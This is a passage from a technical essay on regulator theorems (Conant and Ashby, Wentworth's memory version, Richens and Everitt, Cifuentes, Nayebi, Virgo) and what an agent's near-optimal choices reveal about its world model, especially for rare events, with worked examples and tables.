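The original p(Z) is a mixture of Q₁ and Q₂, with weights p/(p + p′) and p′/(p + p′). If D₁ and D₂ differ, the entropy of the mixture is strictly greater than the weighted average of the two entropies, so at least one of the alternatives achieves lower entropy and the original regulator wasn't optimal. If D₁ and D₂ are the same, the regulator can give r1 after both inputs without changing p(Z), so using two responses is unnecessarily complex.

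This is essentially the 1970 lemma. When x and x′ give the same posterior, the difference between them carries no information about the state, so a regulator that responds differently to them is in effect choosing between responses at random.

Harwood's example of imperfect knowledge is a system whose state is a string of ten bits, of which the regulator sees only the first five. The new theorem covers this case, unlike the 1970 one, but here it establishes only that the response is a function of the input. This is because the five visible bits are part of the state, so each of the 32 possible inputs has its own posterior. The distinction between input and posterior matters when the input contains irrelevant detail, such as the accent of the pilot who reports a blockage.

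### Recoding utility as entropy

Wentworth proposed the coin-toss construction, which adds more noise to the record of worse outcomes. In the comments on his post, he claimed that it turns any problem of maximising expected utility into an equivalent problem of minimising entropy. The designer subtracts a constant from the utilities so that none is above zero, then adds −U bits of noise to an outcome with utility U, using a biased coin for any fraction of a bit.

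A case with two utilities shows that the two problems aren't equivalent. Suppose the utilities are 0 and −1, recorded as no toss and one fair toss.

| Policy | Expected utility | Probabilities of "no toss", heads, tails | Entropy of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 chance of −1 | −0.7 | 0.3, 0.35, 0.35 | 1.58 bits |
| Certainty of −1 | −1 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit |

The policy with a 0.7 chance of −1 has the higher expected utility, but the policy that always gets −1 has the lower entropy. The reason is that the record's entropy has two parts:

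H(record) = H(U) + average number of bits from the tosses

The tosses contribute −E[U], as Wentworth wanted. But H(U), the uncertainty about which utility occurs, also counts, and it favours a reliably bad policy. In the example, it adds 0.881 bits to the better policy's entropy and nothing to the worse one's.

Another commenter noticed the extra term and proposed a correction that includes the logarithm of each outcome's probability. This makes the equivalence exact, at least where the corrected number of bits isn't negative. But the number of bits assigned to an outcome then depends on how often it occurs, which depends on the regulator, so the designer can't write down the measure of success before knowing how the regulator behaves.

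Using more tosses for each unit of utility can restore the right ranking, as it did in the garbage example, but no fixed number works for every probability. With three tosses per unit, a policy with a 0.9 chance of −1 scores 0.469 + 2.7 ≈ 3.17 bits, so it still ranks as worse than certain failure, which scores 3 bits. A policy that avoids the loss only one time in a million needs 22 tosses per unit to rank as better than certain failure.

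For any single problem with finitely many inputs and responses, some number of tosses is large enough. With k utility levels, H(U) contributes at most log₂ k, so it can't reverse the ranking once the tosses multiply the smallest gap in expected utility beyond log₂ k. Wentworth's suggestion therefore works as an approximation, but a designer who knows enough to choose the number of tosses could just as well maximise expected utility directly.

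### Keeping information for a later task

A jammed switch still satisfies the posterior version of the theorem, because a constant response is a function of the posterior too. To get a stronger conclusion, Wentworth separates the time at which the regulator receives its data from the time at which it has to act. Events happen in this order:

1. The regulator receives the input X.
2. It stores a memory M, which depends on X, and loses access to X itself.
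3. A second input, Y, selects the *game*, a task that determines which response is best in which state.
4. The regulator responds on the basis of M and Y alone.

An airport manager might read a long weather report, keep a short note, and learn later whether the day's decision is about de-icing crews or extra fuel. The note has to be good enough for either decision. In Wentworth's formula, the choice of game, Y, is independent of X and S, so learning Y reveals nothing more about the state.

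The regulator has to maximise expected utility over all inputs and games. Among the memories that make this possible, it must use one that holds the least information, measured by H(M). To simplify the proof, Wentworth assumes that each combination of X and Y has only one optimal response.

He also needs the set of games to be "sufficiently rich". This *richness condition* requires that any two inputs with different posteriors have different best responses in at least one game. The same game doesn't have to work for every pair.

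The theorem is that a minimal memory is the same for two inputs if and only if they have the same posterior. To prove this, first suppose two inputs have the same posterior. They pose the same problem in every game, and since the best responses are unique, they also have the same best response. The regulator therefore loses nothing by storing the same memory for both.

Suppose the regulator stores the same memory for two inputs with different posteriors. By the richness condition, some game requires different responses to them. In that game, the regulator's response depends only on M and Y, which are the same for both inputs, so the response must be wrong for at least one of them. This lowers the regulator's expected utility if the inputs and the game all have positive probability. An optimal memory must therefore distinguish the two inputs.

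Every optimal memory thus distinguishes inputs with different posteriors, and distinguishing them is enough to make a memory optimal. A memory that also distinguished inputs with the same posterior would have a higher H(M), so it wouldn't be minimal.

Games that satisfy the richness condition always exist. *Natural Abstraction*, an online post from 2023, gives a short proof for any two different posteriors. Treat each posterior as an arrow whose coordinates are the probabilities of the states, scale both arrows to length one, and use their coordinates as the payoffs of two responses. The expected payoff of a response is greatest when its arrow points in the same direction as the posterior, so each posterior favours its own response. For posteriors that give S = 1 a probability of 0.2 and 0.4, with S = 0 as the only other state, the payoffs are:

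| Response | Payoff if S = 1 | Payoff if S = 0 | Expected payoff at 0.2 | Expected payoff at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.243 | 0.970 | 0.825 | 0.679 |
| r2 | 0.555 | 0.832 | 0.777 | 0.721 |

What matters for Wentworth's theorem is whether such games actually come up.

A single game can satisfy the condition if it has enough responses. Suppose the regulator must name a number, and its penalty is the squared difference between that number and S. The best number is then the posterior probability that S = 1, so different posteriors require different responses. But the regulator could choose the number as soon as it sees X and store only that number. With several coarse games, M has to serve more than one purpose, which is closer to what people usually expect of a model.

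*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that a regulator needs to model only its utility, not the full outcomes, to maximise that utility. This is right for one fixed task, and it doesn't contradict the theorem, because the rest of the posterior is necessary only under the richness condition. The post also calls the result a corollary of the minimal map theorem, which states that the posterior is the smallest summary of X that keeps everything relevant to S. Wentworth built his argument around that theorem, and in his reply he at least somewhat endorsed the criticism, even for his own version.

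### Three inputs and two games

Suppose that S is 0 or 1 and that there are three equally likely inputs, x1, x2 and x3. The probability that S = 1 is 0.2 given x1, 0.4 given x2 and 0.9 given x3.

In the guessing game, the regulator names a value for S and gets 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It should guess 0 after x1 and x2 and guess 1 after x3, so this game separates only x3 from the others. In the betting game, the regulator can decline and get nothing, or accept and get 0.7 if S = 1 and −0.3 if S = 0. If q is the probability that S = 1, accepting is worth

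0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3

on average. The regulator should therefore decline after x1, where the bet is worth −0.1, and accept after x2 and x3, where it is worth 0.1 and 0.6. The two games together separate all three inputs, so they satisfy the richness condition and a minimal memory needs three labels.

Let δ be the probability that the bet comes up, with the guessing game coming up otherwise. A regulator that stores the same label for x1 and x2 still guesses perfectly well. In the betting game, it must either accept after both or decline after both, and either way it averages zero over the two. With separate labels, it would have gained 0.1 after x2, which occurs a third of the time. The shared label therefore costs 0.1/3 = 1/30 each time the bet comes up, or δ/30 per occasion overall. It also lowers H(M) from log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits to 0.918 bits, a saving of 0.67 bits. The other ways of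 sharing labels can be worked out similarly:

| Inputs that share a label | H(M) | Expected utility lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.585 bits | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | 0.918 bits | δ/30 |
| x2 and x3 | 0.918 bits | (1 − δ)/15 |
| x1 and x3 | 0.918 bits | δ/30 + (1 − δ)/5 |
| All three | 0 bits | δ/30 + 4(1 − δ)/15 |

If δ is strictly between 0 and 1, only the memory with three labels loses nothing.

### Labels for posteriors

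The three labels could be "red", "green" and "blue", and the numbers 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 need not appear in M. Wentworth's proof shows only that M matches the posterior one to one, although he writes that M "definitely has to store exactly the posterior". If the posteriors were 0.1, 0.45 and 0.6 instead, the regulator could use the same three labels, and in these two games it would respond to each label as before.

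*Natural Abstraction* makes this objection in general terms. Systems with different posteriors can group the inputs in the same way, so M alone doesn't determine the posterior. According to the post, the regulator as a whole must still reflect the posterior if it responds optimally in every possible game, because a change in the posterior would change the best response in some of them. But this part of the information doesn't have to pass from X into M, because a designer can build it into the responses in advance.

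With a limited set of games, even an observer who sees all of the regulator's responses can infer the posteriors only roughly. In the example, the responses show that the posterior is below 0.3 for "red", between 0.3 and 0.5 for "green", and above 0.5 for "blue". Adding games with other thresholds would narrow these ranges.

Good labels are also of limited use to a regulator that misreads them. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) considers agents that distort Bayesian posteriors in a way that doesn't depend on the signal received. Within this broad class, Bayes' law is the only rule under which more information never makes an agent worse off in any decision and always makes it better off in at least one. Wentworth's regulator avoids this problem because it is assumed to be optimal.

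The two-stage theorem still improves on the 1970 result, because M is inside the regulator and can't be constant if two inputs have different posteriors. But Wentworth assumes that all the information from X has to pass through M, and the theorem then determines which inputs M must distinguish. It doesn't determine whether the regulator works out M by simulating the system or looks it up in a list.

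### Null inputs, null games and ties

The theorem constrains the memory for every input that occurs, however rare. For a null input, one with probability zero, the joint probabilities of X and S don't define a posterior, because calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero. A designer might supply one anyway, perhaps from a sensor's specification. Suppose a reading x4 never occurs, but would imply a probability of 0.1 that S = 1. Storing x4 under "blue", whose posterior is 0.9, changes neither the expected utility nor H(M), so a minimal memory can do that.

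The games now have the same weakness, because each contributes to expected utility in proportion to its probability. If δ = 0, the betting game is on the list but never comes up. Accepting and declining are then equally good after every input, so the optimal regulator is not unique, although the proof assumes it is. The regulator can use one label for x1 and x2 without lowering expected utility, and a minimal memory does so, even though the two posteriors differ and a game on the list would separate them. The richness condition therefore has to refer to games with positive probability.

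Wentworth says he assumes uniqueness mainly for convenience and that the conclusion holds without it, but this is true only if the richness condition also becomes stricter. Suppose the posterior after x1 is exactly 0.3 instead of 0.2. Accepting and declining are then equally good after x1, while only accepting is best after x2. The sets of best responses differ, but the regulator can accept after both inputs and give them the same label. Ruling this out requires a game with positive probability in which *no* response is best after both inputs.

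### Rare games and the price of memory

Wentworth's theorem requires a separate label for x2 whether the bet comes up half the time or one time in a million. At δ = 0.000001, the label adds only about 0.00000003 to expected utility, yet it takes up 0.67 bits of memory on every occasion. The theorem still requires it because memory use matters only once expected utility is maximized, so any gain in expected utility, however small, justifies any amount of storage.

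If each bit of memory reduces utility by c, giving x1 and x2 the same label saves 2c/3 units of utility and loses δ/30, so it is worthwhile whenever δ is below 20c. If c is 0.01, the regulator should store the difference between x1 and x2 only if the bet comes up more than a fifth of the time. A regulator can therefore handle rare cases badly and still be near-optimal, as it can with rare states under the entropy criterion.

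If the designer instead has room for only two labels, it is better for x1 and x2 to share a label in the guessing game, and for x2 and x3 to share one in the betting game. The best overall choice changes when δ passes 2/3, although the posteriors stay the same. The best use of a limited memory depends on how often each game occurs, much as Conant and Ashby's response map depended on how often each state occurs.

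Some memories have more than one label but too few to separate all the posteriors. According to *Natural Abstraction*, no such memory can be the best of its size for every utility function. The best memories of different sizes may also have little in common. One of the post's examples has six equally likely inputs in two rows and three columns. The regulator gets 0 for playing safe, 8 for betting on the right row, or 21 for betting on the right column, and loses 1,000 for a wrong bet.

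| Number of labels | Best memory | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 0 |
| 2 | The row | 8 |
| 3 | The column | 21 |

The third label adds more than the second, but to get the full benefit, the regulator must stop storing the row. If it keeps the two row labels and splits one of them, it gets only about 10.2. A designer who adds labels one at a time and never removes an old distinction would therefore miss the best memory.

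One can also compare memories without assigning probabilities to the games. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* describes the statistician David Blackwell's way of ranking sources of information, in which a more informative source produces more spread-out posteriors. In the example, giving x1 and x2 the same label replaces the posteriors 0.2 and 0.4 with 0.3 but leaves the overall average at 0.5. The smaller memory is therefore no better than the full one in any game, and it is worse in the betting game.

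*Natural Abstraction* extends Blackwell's theorem to Wentworth's setting, where utility depends on X only through S. A memory with one label for each posterior is at least as good as any other memory for every utility function, and any memory with fewer labels is worse for at least one. As the post points out, a comparison over all utility functions is a worst-case comparison, so doing worse in a single game disqualifies a memory, however rarely that game comes up.

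The probabilities of the states don't affect this ranking either, as long as they are positive. For a state with a probability of one in a million, some utility function has payoffs a million times larger, which cancels out the state's rarity. The post also measures memory size by the number of labels, as Ashby did with variety. By that measure, a separate label for a one-in-a-million input counts as much as any other, while under H(M) it adds only about 0.00002 bits.

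Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, suggested in the comments on Wentworth's post that the two-stage theorem could explain why neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks build and use internal models of their environments. He doubted that real training data would be varied enough to satisfy the richness condition exactly, but he expected a network to store whatever information had affected its performance so far in training. This claim is weaker than the theorem's, and it implies that tasks that rarely come up in training have little effect on what the network stores.

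Wentworth replied that this was basically correct, but that applying the theorem to a particular network would take some care in choosing S, X, M and Y. For a network that labels photographs, X might be the training data, M the trained weights and Y a new photograph. If S is the object in the new photograph, then Y carries information about S, which Wentworth's formula doesn't allow. If S is the general relation between photographs and labels, Y can select the task. Even then, the theorem requires the network to be exactly optimal. Later theorems relax this condition by allowing limited regret.

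## Success across many goals and environments

Three later results allow the agent limited regret, meaning a limited shortfall from the best achievable performance, but they require it to stay within that limit across many environments or many goals. An observer can then recover probabilities, and in one case causes, from the agent's choices. How much the observer learns about rare events depends on whether the limit applies to each goal separately or only on average.

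### Shifts in the environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study an agent that makes a single decision. They describe its environment by a causal Bayesian network, a graph with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each value of a variable given its direct causes. A *local intervention* changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to one value. A mixture chooses among local interventions at random, with fixed probabilities. The agent knows which shift has occurred, and its expected utility must come within δ of the best possible:

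E[U] ≥ max E[U] − δ, for every mixture of local interventions

Expected utility averages over the states of the environment, but the condition does not average over the shifts, so an agent that does badly under even one shift fails it.

In the betting game from Wentworth's two-stage theorem, an observer can infer the probability that S = 1 from when the agent accepts the bet. Accepting pays 0.7 if S = 1 and −0.3 if S = 0, so the agent should accept when S = 1 has a probability above 0.3. Suppose the true probability is 0.2, unknown to the observer. A mixture that forces S to 1 with probability m, and otherwise leaves it alone, raises the probability to m + 0.2(1 − m). An optimal agent starts to accept at m = 0.125, from which the observer can calculate the original 0.2. If the agent's expected payoff may fall short of the optimum by up to δ = 0.01, the agent can switch anywhere between m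 = 0.1125 and m = 0.1375, so the observer's estimate lies between 0.188 and 0.211.

Richens and Everitt's theorem extends this idea to every variable that affects the utility. If the agent is optimal, their procedure recovers the graph and its probabilities exactly. Otherwise, the error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

A state that is rare before the shift still counts in full, because some shift makes it common. Small probabilities are harder to estimate. If S = 1 had a probability of 0.001 in the betting game, an agent with δ = 0.01 could lead the observer to any estimate from zero to about 0.015. To bring the error below 0.001, δ would have to be below about 0.0007. For the same reason, weak causal links can be missing from the recovered graph.

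The theorem also assumes that the best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment, which excludes problems that can be solved by always making the same decision. Even with this assumption, it holds only for "almost all" environments. In the exceptions, a variable might change how widely the utility varies but not its average, so it would not affect the choices of an agent that maximises the average.

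Richens and Everitt also assume that the decision doesn't influence the environment variables that affect the utility. This holds in Conant and Ashby's set-up, where the response doesn't change the system state, but not in most control over several steps. Richens and Everitt expected that this assumption could be removed, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with an extension to sequences of decisions. Richens and Everitt also tried recovering causal models from simulated agents in 1,000 random environments, each with a binary decision and two binary hidden variables, and measured how the average errors depended on the regret.

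### Reading transition probabilities off an agent's choices

The next result keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that moves through a finite set of states. In each state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. Each sub-goal must be met now, at the next step or eventually. The goal's *depth* is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For example, "eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher at the next step" has depth 2.

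The agent must satisfy the following condition for every goal of depth n or less:

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × (best achievable probability)

With δ = 0.1, for example, an agent must have at least a 45% chance of achieving a goal that the best agent achieves half the time. This probability is calculated separately for each goal, averaging over the chance events along the way, so success on an easy goal can't make up for failure on a hard one.

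Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent sees the state exactly, that it never acts at random, and that the environment is *communicating*, which means that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other with positive probability. To recover a transition probability, an observer proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a state s, an action a and a possible next state s′. Let P be the unknown probability that a leads from s to s′.
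2. Choose a number of attempts, N. For each attempt, the agent has to return to s and take action a.
3. Set a goal that the agent can achieve in two ways. It can go left first and then reach s′ on at most k of the N attempts, or go right first and then reach s′ on more than k of them.
4. Record only the first move, which reveals which of the two the agent is trying to do.
5. Repeat this with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the agent goes left. If this first happens at k*, estimate P as k*/N.

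The agent can't influence whether an attempt succeeds, so the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. With N = 10 and P = 0.3, the chances are:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | right |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | right |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | right |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | left |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | left |

An optimal agent switches at k = 3, and the estimate is 3/10. An agent with δ = 0.2 must switch there too, because going left at k = 2 would give it only 62% of the best achievable chance. An agent with δ = 0.4 could switch at either 2 or 3.

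Each attempt adds two sub-goals and the first move adds one, so N attempts need a depth of 2N + 1. The published bound, where P̂ is the estimate, is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The bound goes to zero as n grows, for any δ below 1. An agent that achieves 1% of the best possible success rate at a depth of 199,801 has the same bound as an optimal agent at a depth of 1,999.

### A transition with probability 0.001

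For P = 0.001 and an optimal agent, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. It falls to 0.001 at depth 1,999. Up to that point the bound allows an estimate of zero, as if the transition were impossible. With δ = 0.1, the corresponding depth is 2,221. An error of at most 10% of P takes a hundred times as many sub-goals:

| P | Depth at which the bound equals P | Depth at which it equals P/10 |
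|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 201 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 1,801 |
| 0.01 | 199 | 19,801 |
| 0.001 | 1,999 | 199,801 |
| 0.000001 | 1,999,999 | 199,999,801 |

(All these depths are for δ = 0.)

The bound still has some use at smaller depths. An estimate of zero at depth 101 implies that P is at most about 2%, but it can't distinguish a probability of 0.1% from zero.

Part of this is slack in the proof, which uses a general inequality about averages and spreads. An optimal agent starts to go right at k = 0 once a success in N attempts is more likely than not, which for P = 0.001 happens at N = 693, or depth 1,387. Below that depth, its answers to these questions are exactly those it would give if the transition were impossible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that for any finite depth there can be low-probability transitions that the agent doesn't have to learn. (Their pseudocode starts at k = 1 and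 subtracts a half from k*, so it can't return an estimate of zero, although the version in the proof can.)

Rare transitions are different from rarely visited states. Even if the agent would almost never reach a state s by chance, the goals require it to reach s N times, and "eventually" means there is no deadline. The agent must therefore know what its actions do in s as accurately as in any other state. Under the entropy criterion, by contrast, a rarely visited state adds almost nothing to H(Z).

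This assumes that every state is reachable from every other state. If s′ is an explosion that destroys the airport, the agent can't return for another attempt, and the theorem doesn't apply. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals may have to succeed at such tasks without repeated attempts because failure could kill them. But an environment that includes the animal's death as a state isn't communicating, so the theorem would have to be modified to support this suggestion.

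### Experiments with agents that break the condition

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified recovery procedure, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures. They used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents for each length of training, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps. Each agent built an explicit model from its experience and planned with it, but the recovery procedure used only the agent's choices.

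| Training steps | Mean error at depth 10 | At depth 50 | At depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely on some goals at every training length and goal depth. The theorem therefore guaranteed nothing about these agents, but the procedure still recovered fairly accurate probabilities on average. More training improved accuracy at every depth, but using deeper goals hardly improved it beyond depth 50, probably because the procedure can't be more accurate than the agent's own model.

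The experiment is encouraging for agents with low average regret, but it provides little evidence about rare events. Recording a transition of probability 0.001 as impossible produces an error of only 0.001, a thirtieth of the lowest mean error in the table. The experiment also doesn't test whether agents without an explicit model acquire one, since all of its agents started with one.

### Objections and extensions

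Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions, the first being that the agent never acts at random. If the agent can act randomly, the theorem requires δ below 1/2, because an agent that chooses its first move by tossing a fair coin and then acts optimally always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing about P. Below 1/2 the recovery works, but with a weaker bound. For P = 0.001 and δ = 0, the bound reaches 0.001 only at a depth of about 7,500.

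Cifuentes also shows that far fewer goals are enough. Instead of every way of getting at most k successes, the agent chooses between a run of r successes and a run of q failures. For agents that don't act at random, the error then shrinks in proportion to log N/N, which is faster than 1/√N. But this procedure can still take longer to detect a rare transition. The most favourable comparison is between one success and N failures in a row, and for P = 0.001 an optimal agent prefers the success only from N = 6,905 onwards. Until then the estimate is zero. With the original goals, 693 attempts are enough for an optimal agent to reveal that the transition is possible.

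The second assumption is that the agent sees the state. Cifuentes proves that the probabilities can still be recovered if it doesn't, even if all states look the same to it. Cifuentes explains that the agent needs to know P only to choose its first move. After that, it can achieve the best possible success rate by acting at random, since it will eventually reach s and take action a often enough. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing it has.

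These explanations also show that the result depends heavily on the choice of goals. As Cifuentes points out, a penalty for taking too long might make the result false, because acting at random would no longer be optimal. If the goals referred only to the agent's observations, an agent that receives the same observation in every state could be optimal without having any information about the transitions.

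In both of the theorems so far, the agent receives a description of the goal or shift, and the observer recovers the model by changing that description. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers an agent that has no such input and has to work out its situation from experience. The agent's knowledge of the world must then be in its memory, as in Wentworth's two-stage version.

### Average regret as a series of bets

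*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the condition on every goal with a limit on average regret over a distribution of tasks. It also allows the agent to act at random. Nayebi supports the result with proofs and reports no experiments.

The proofs treat each task as a bet on one of two sides, such as "at most k successes" and "more than k successes". If one side wins with probability u, the other wins with probability 1 − u. The *margin* of the bet is m = |u − 1/2|, its distance from a coin toss. Let w be the probability that the agent chooses the worse side. Its regret, as a fraction of the best achievable success rate, is then

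regret = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

| Chance that the better side wins | Margin | Regret from always choosing the worse side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.990 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.667 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.333 |
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.039 |

Low regret therefore implies few wrong choices only where the margin is large. Nayebi picks a minimum margin γ and writes c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) for the regret at that margin. For any bet with a margin of at least γ, the probability of a wrong choice is at most the regret divided by c(γ), but there is no such limit for bets with smaller margins.

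For a fully observed environment, Nayebi uses the same goals as Richens and colleagues, with equal weight on every transition and every threshold k. But the observer now counts how often the agent goes right over all thresholds, subtracts a half and divides by N, instead of basing the estimate on the first k at which the agent goes left. Suppose the agent with N = 10 and P = 0.3 wrongly goes left at k = 0 and answers every other question correctly. Using the first k at which it goes left gives an estimate of zero, while Nayebi's estimate falls only from 0.25 to 0.15.

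If the average regret is at most δ̄, then the error, averaged over all transitions, satisfies

average |P̂ − P| ≤ t(γ)/√N + δ̄/c(γ) + O(1/N)

where t(γ) = √[(1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)] and O(1/N) stands for a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The first term covers thresholds near the median, where the bets are too close for regret to say anything. The second covers wrong choices on the clearer bets. Raising γ makes the second term smaller but the first one larger. With γ = 0.25, N = 10,000 and δ̄ = 0.01, the two terms are about 0.017 and 0.015.

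More attempts shrink only the first term. The second is always above δ̄, because c(γ) is less than 1 for every permitted γ. Some error can remain whatever the proof method, because an agent can know nothing about 1% of the transitions, at any depth, and still have an average regret of at most 1% if it is optimal on the rest. When the regret limit applies to every goal, greater depth eventually removes the error for any δ below 1.

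### Distinctions that the tasks barely test

Suppose an agent treats a transition of probability 0.001 as impossible, and the goals allow 10,000 attempts. It always goes left, which is correct for every threshold except k = 0 to k = 9. At k = 0 it bets that none of the attempts will succeed, which has a probability of about 0.00005, so its regret on that goal is above 0.9999. But its average regret over all 10,001 thresholds is only about 0.0008.

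Greater depth doesn't help much, because wrong answers make up about 0.001 of the thresholds at any depth. An agent can therefore have an average regret of 0.001 and still treat every transition this rare as impossible, even at depth 20,001. If the condition applied to every goal with δ = 0.1, the bound would rule this out from just above depth 2,221.

An agent with low average regret can also be wrong about a common transition when there are many possible transitions. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so each has a weight of 0.0005 in the average. An agent with an average regret of 0.0005 could be wrong in every bet about one of them, even one that always happens.

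Nayebi's results for partially observed environments make this dependence on weight explicit. The tasks are bets on what the agent will observe after a given sequence of actions. Suppose two histories end in the same observation but require opposite bets, both with a margin of at least γ. As in Wentworth's proof, an agent whose memory is the same after both histories loses on at least one of them. Low regret therefore limits how often the agent's memory can be the same after two such histories.

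If the tests fall into separate groups, and group i has weight pᵢ, then

(probability of a merged pair and a test that needs it kept apart) ≤ 2δ̄ / (pᵢ c(γ))

where the probability is for tests drawn from that group. For an average regret of 0.001, this gives:

| Weight of the group | Limit for margins of at least 0.25 | Limit for margins of at least 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
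| 0.01 | 0.3 | none |
| 0.001 | none | none |

"None" means the formula gives a number above 1, which doesn't restrict a probability. So a distinction can go unlearned either because its tests are rare or because they are close to coin tosses. In Wentworth's exact version, a game with a one-in-a-million probability was enough to force a separate label.

Nayebi also has to exclude evaluations in which one side is almost always the better bet, since a constant policy would then have low regret. Nayebi calls this kind of success by a constant policy a pitfall of the original theorem, and therefore requires that a positive share of the bets clearly favour each side.

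When an agent can't see the state, whether its low regret reveals the underlying transition probabilities depends on whether its goals are about hidden states or observations. Cifuentes proves that the probabilities can be recovered when the goals are about hidden states. Nayebi sets goals about observations and writes that low regret doesn't in general reveal the probabilities. A person who designs the tests can refer to the hidden states only if they know what those states are.

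### More kinds of task, or no exceptions

The three results differ both in the range of tasks and in whether the agent may fail some of them:

| Result | Success is an average over | Must hold without exception for | What an observer recovers | Error on rare items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | Environment states, within one shift | Every mixture of local interventions | Causal graph and probabilities | Small probabilities and weak links can disappear unless regret is very low |
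| Richens and colleagues | Chance events, within one goal | Every goal up to depth n | Transition probabilities | P = 0.001 can look like zero up to depth 1,999, or more if δ > 0 |
| Nayebi | Chance events and tasks | Nothing beyond the overall average | Transition probabilities on average, or distinctions in memory | Unlimited if the weight or margin is too small |

The range of an agent's tasks determines what kind of thing an observer can recover from its choices, and perfect performance can't make up for a narrow range. Richens and colleagues prove this for *myopic* agents, whose goals all concern the next state. Such an agent can be optimal for every one of these goals, yet its choices put no limits on the transition probabilities. This is because all actions might have the same effects, in which case every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

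Nayebi gives a similar example for bets on observations. Suppose the agent will see either all zeros or all ones from now on, whatever it does. Zeros have a probability of 0.6 in one environment and 0.9 in another. The best side of every bet is the same in both, so an observer can't tell the environments apart from perfect bets. The agent's choices can differ if it is offered a lottery as an alternative. It should prefer a lottery with a 70% chance of winning to a bet on zeros in the first environment but not in the second. With K lotteries whose winning probabilities are evenly spaced, an observer can estimate an optimal agent's probability for any event to within 1/(2K). An error of at most 0.001 requires 500 lotteries.

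According to Richens and colleagues, an agent needs strictly more knowledge to handle shifts in the environment than to handle new goals. If two parts of the state change at the same time, the transition probabilities generally don't show which one influences the other. An agent can plan for any goal without knowing this, but it needs to know it if an intervention changes one of the parts.

Because the condition has no exceptions, the agent can't make up for ignorance in one place with success elsewhere. Rarely visited states and unusual shifts count as much as any others, so the agent's knowledge must extend to them too. Measuring small probabilities still takes deep goals or very low regret.

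A low enough average regret can also guarantee low regret on each task with positive weight. If the average regret is δ̄, the regret on a task with weight v is at most δ̄/v. In the environment with 2,000 transitions, goals of depth 2,221 involve 1,111 thresholds for each transition, or about 2.2 million tasks. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 on every task, the average would have to be below about 0.000000045. No average, however low, limits the regret on a task with weight zero, but a condition on every listed goal still applies to that task.

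## Versions that use no probability distribution

A condition that must hold for every listed goal still uses probabilities for the chance events on the way to each goal. Two results from 2025 do not use p(S), the fixed distribution of system states. Virgo and colleagues call an agent a good regulator if it and its environment never leave a chosen set of states. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, judges a regulator by the length of the shortest computer program that can reproduce the record of what happened. Without p(S), the measure of success can't ignore a state because its probability is zero, but both results still leave some cases unconstrained.

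### Staying inside a set

Virgo and colleagues describe the agent and its environment as two deterministic machines. On each time step:

1. The agent, in state x, takes an action that depends only on x.
2. The environment, in state y, moves to a new state y′ and sends the agent a sensor value v. Both depend only on y and the action.
3. The agent moves to a new state x′, which depends only on x and v.

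The joint state (x, y) therefore determines the whole future. An observer chooses a *good set* of joint states, which may concern the environment, such as room temperature, or the agent itself, such as an animal's body temperature. A *regulating set* is a non-empty subset of the good set that the two machines never leave once they are in it. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists.

Suppose a thermostat is either heating or resting. The room warms by 1 °C per step while the thermostat is heating, and cools by 1 °C per step while it is resting. After each step, the thermostat's sensor reports "low" at 20 °C or below, "high" at 24 °C or above, and "middle" in between. The thermostat heats after "low", rests after "high" and stays in its current mode after "middle". The good set contains every joint state with a temperature from 19 °C to 25 °C.

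If the thermostat starts out heating at 20 °C, the room warms to 24 °C, cools to 20 °C and repeats. The eight joint states in this cycle are a regulating set, and the largest regulating set has twelve:

| Thermostat | Temperatures in the cycle | Temperatures in the largest regulating set |
|---|---|---|
| Heating | 20 to 23 °C | 19 to 24 °C |
| Resting | 21 to 24 °C | 20 to 25 °C |

Resting at 19 °C is in the good set but in neither regulating set, because the room cools to 18 °C on the next step. The thermostat would then start heating and bring the room back to 19 °C, but this recovery does not count under the definition.

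### Interpreting agent states as beliefs

The *belief map* B assigns to each agent state the environment states that go with it in the regulating set:

B(x) = {y : (x, y) is in the regulating set}

An observer who uses the cycle interprets the heating thermostat as believing that the room is between 20 °C and 23 °C. These beliefs involve no probabilities, since each temperature is either possible or not. The map runs in the opposite direction to Conant and Ashby's response map h.

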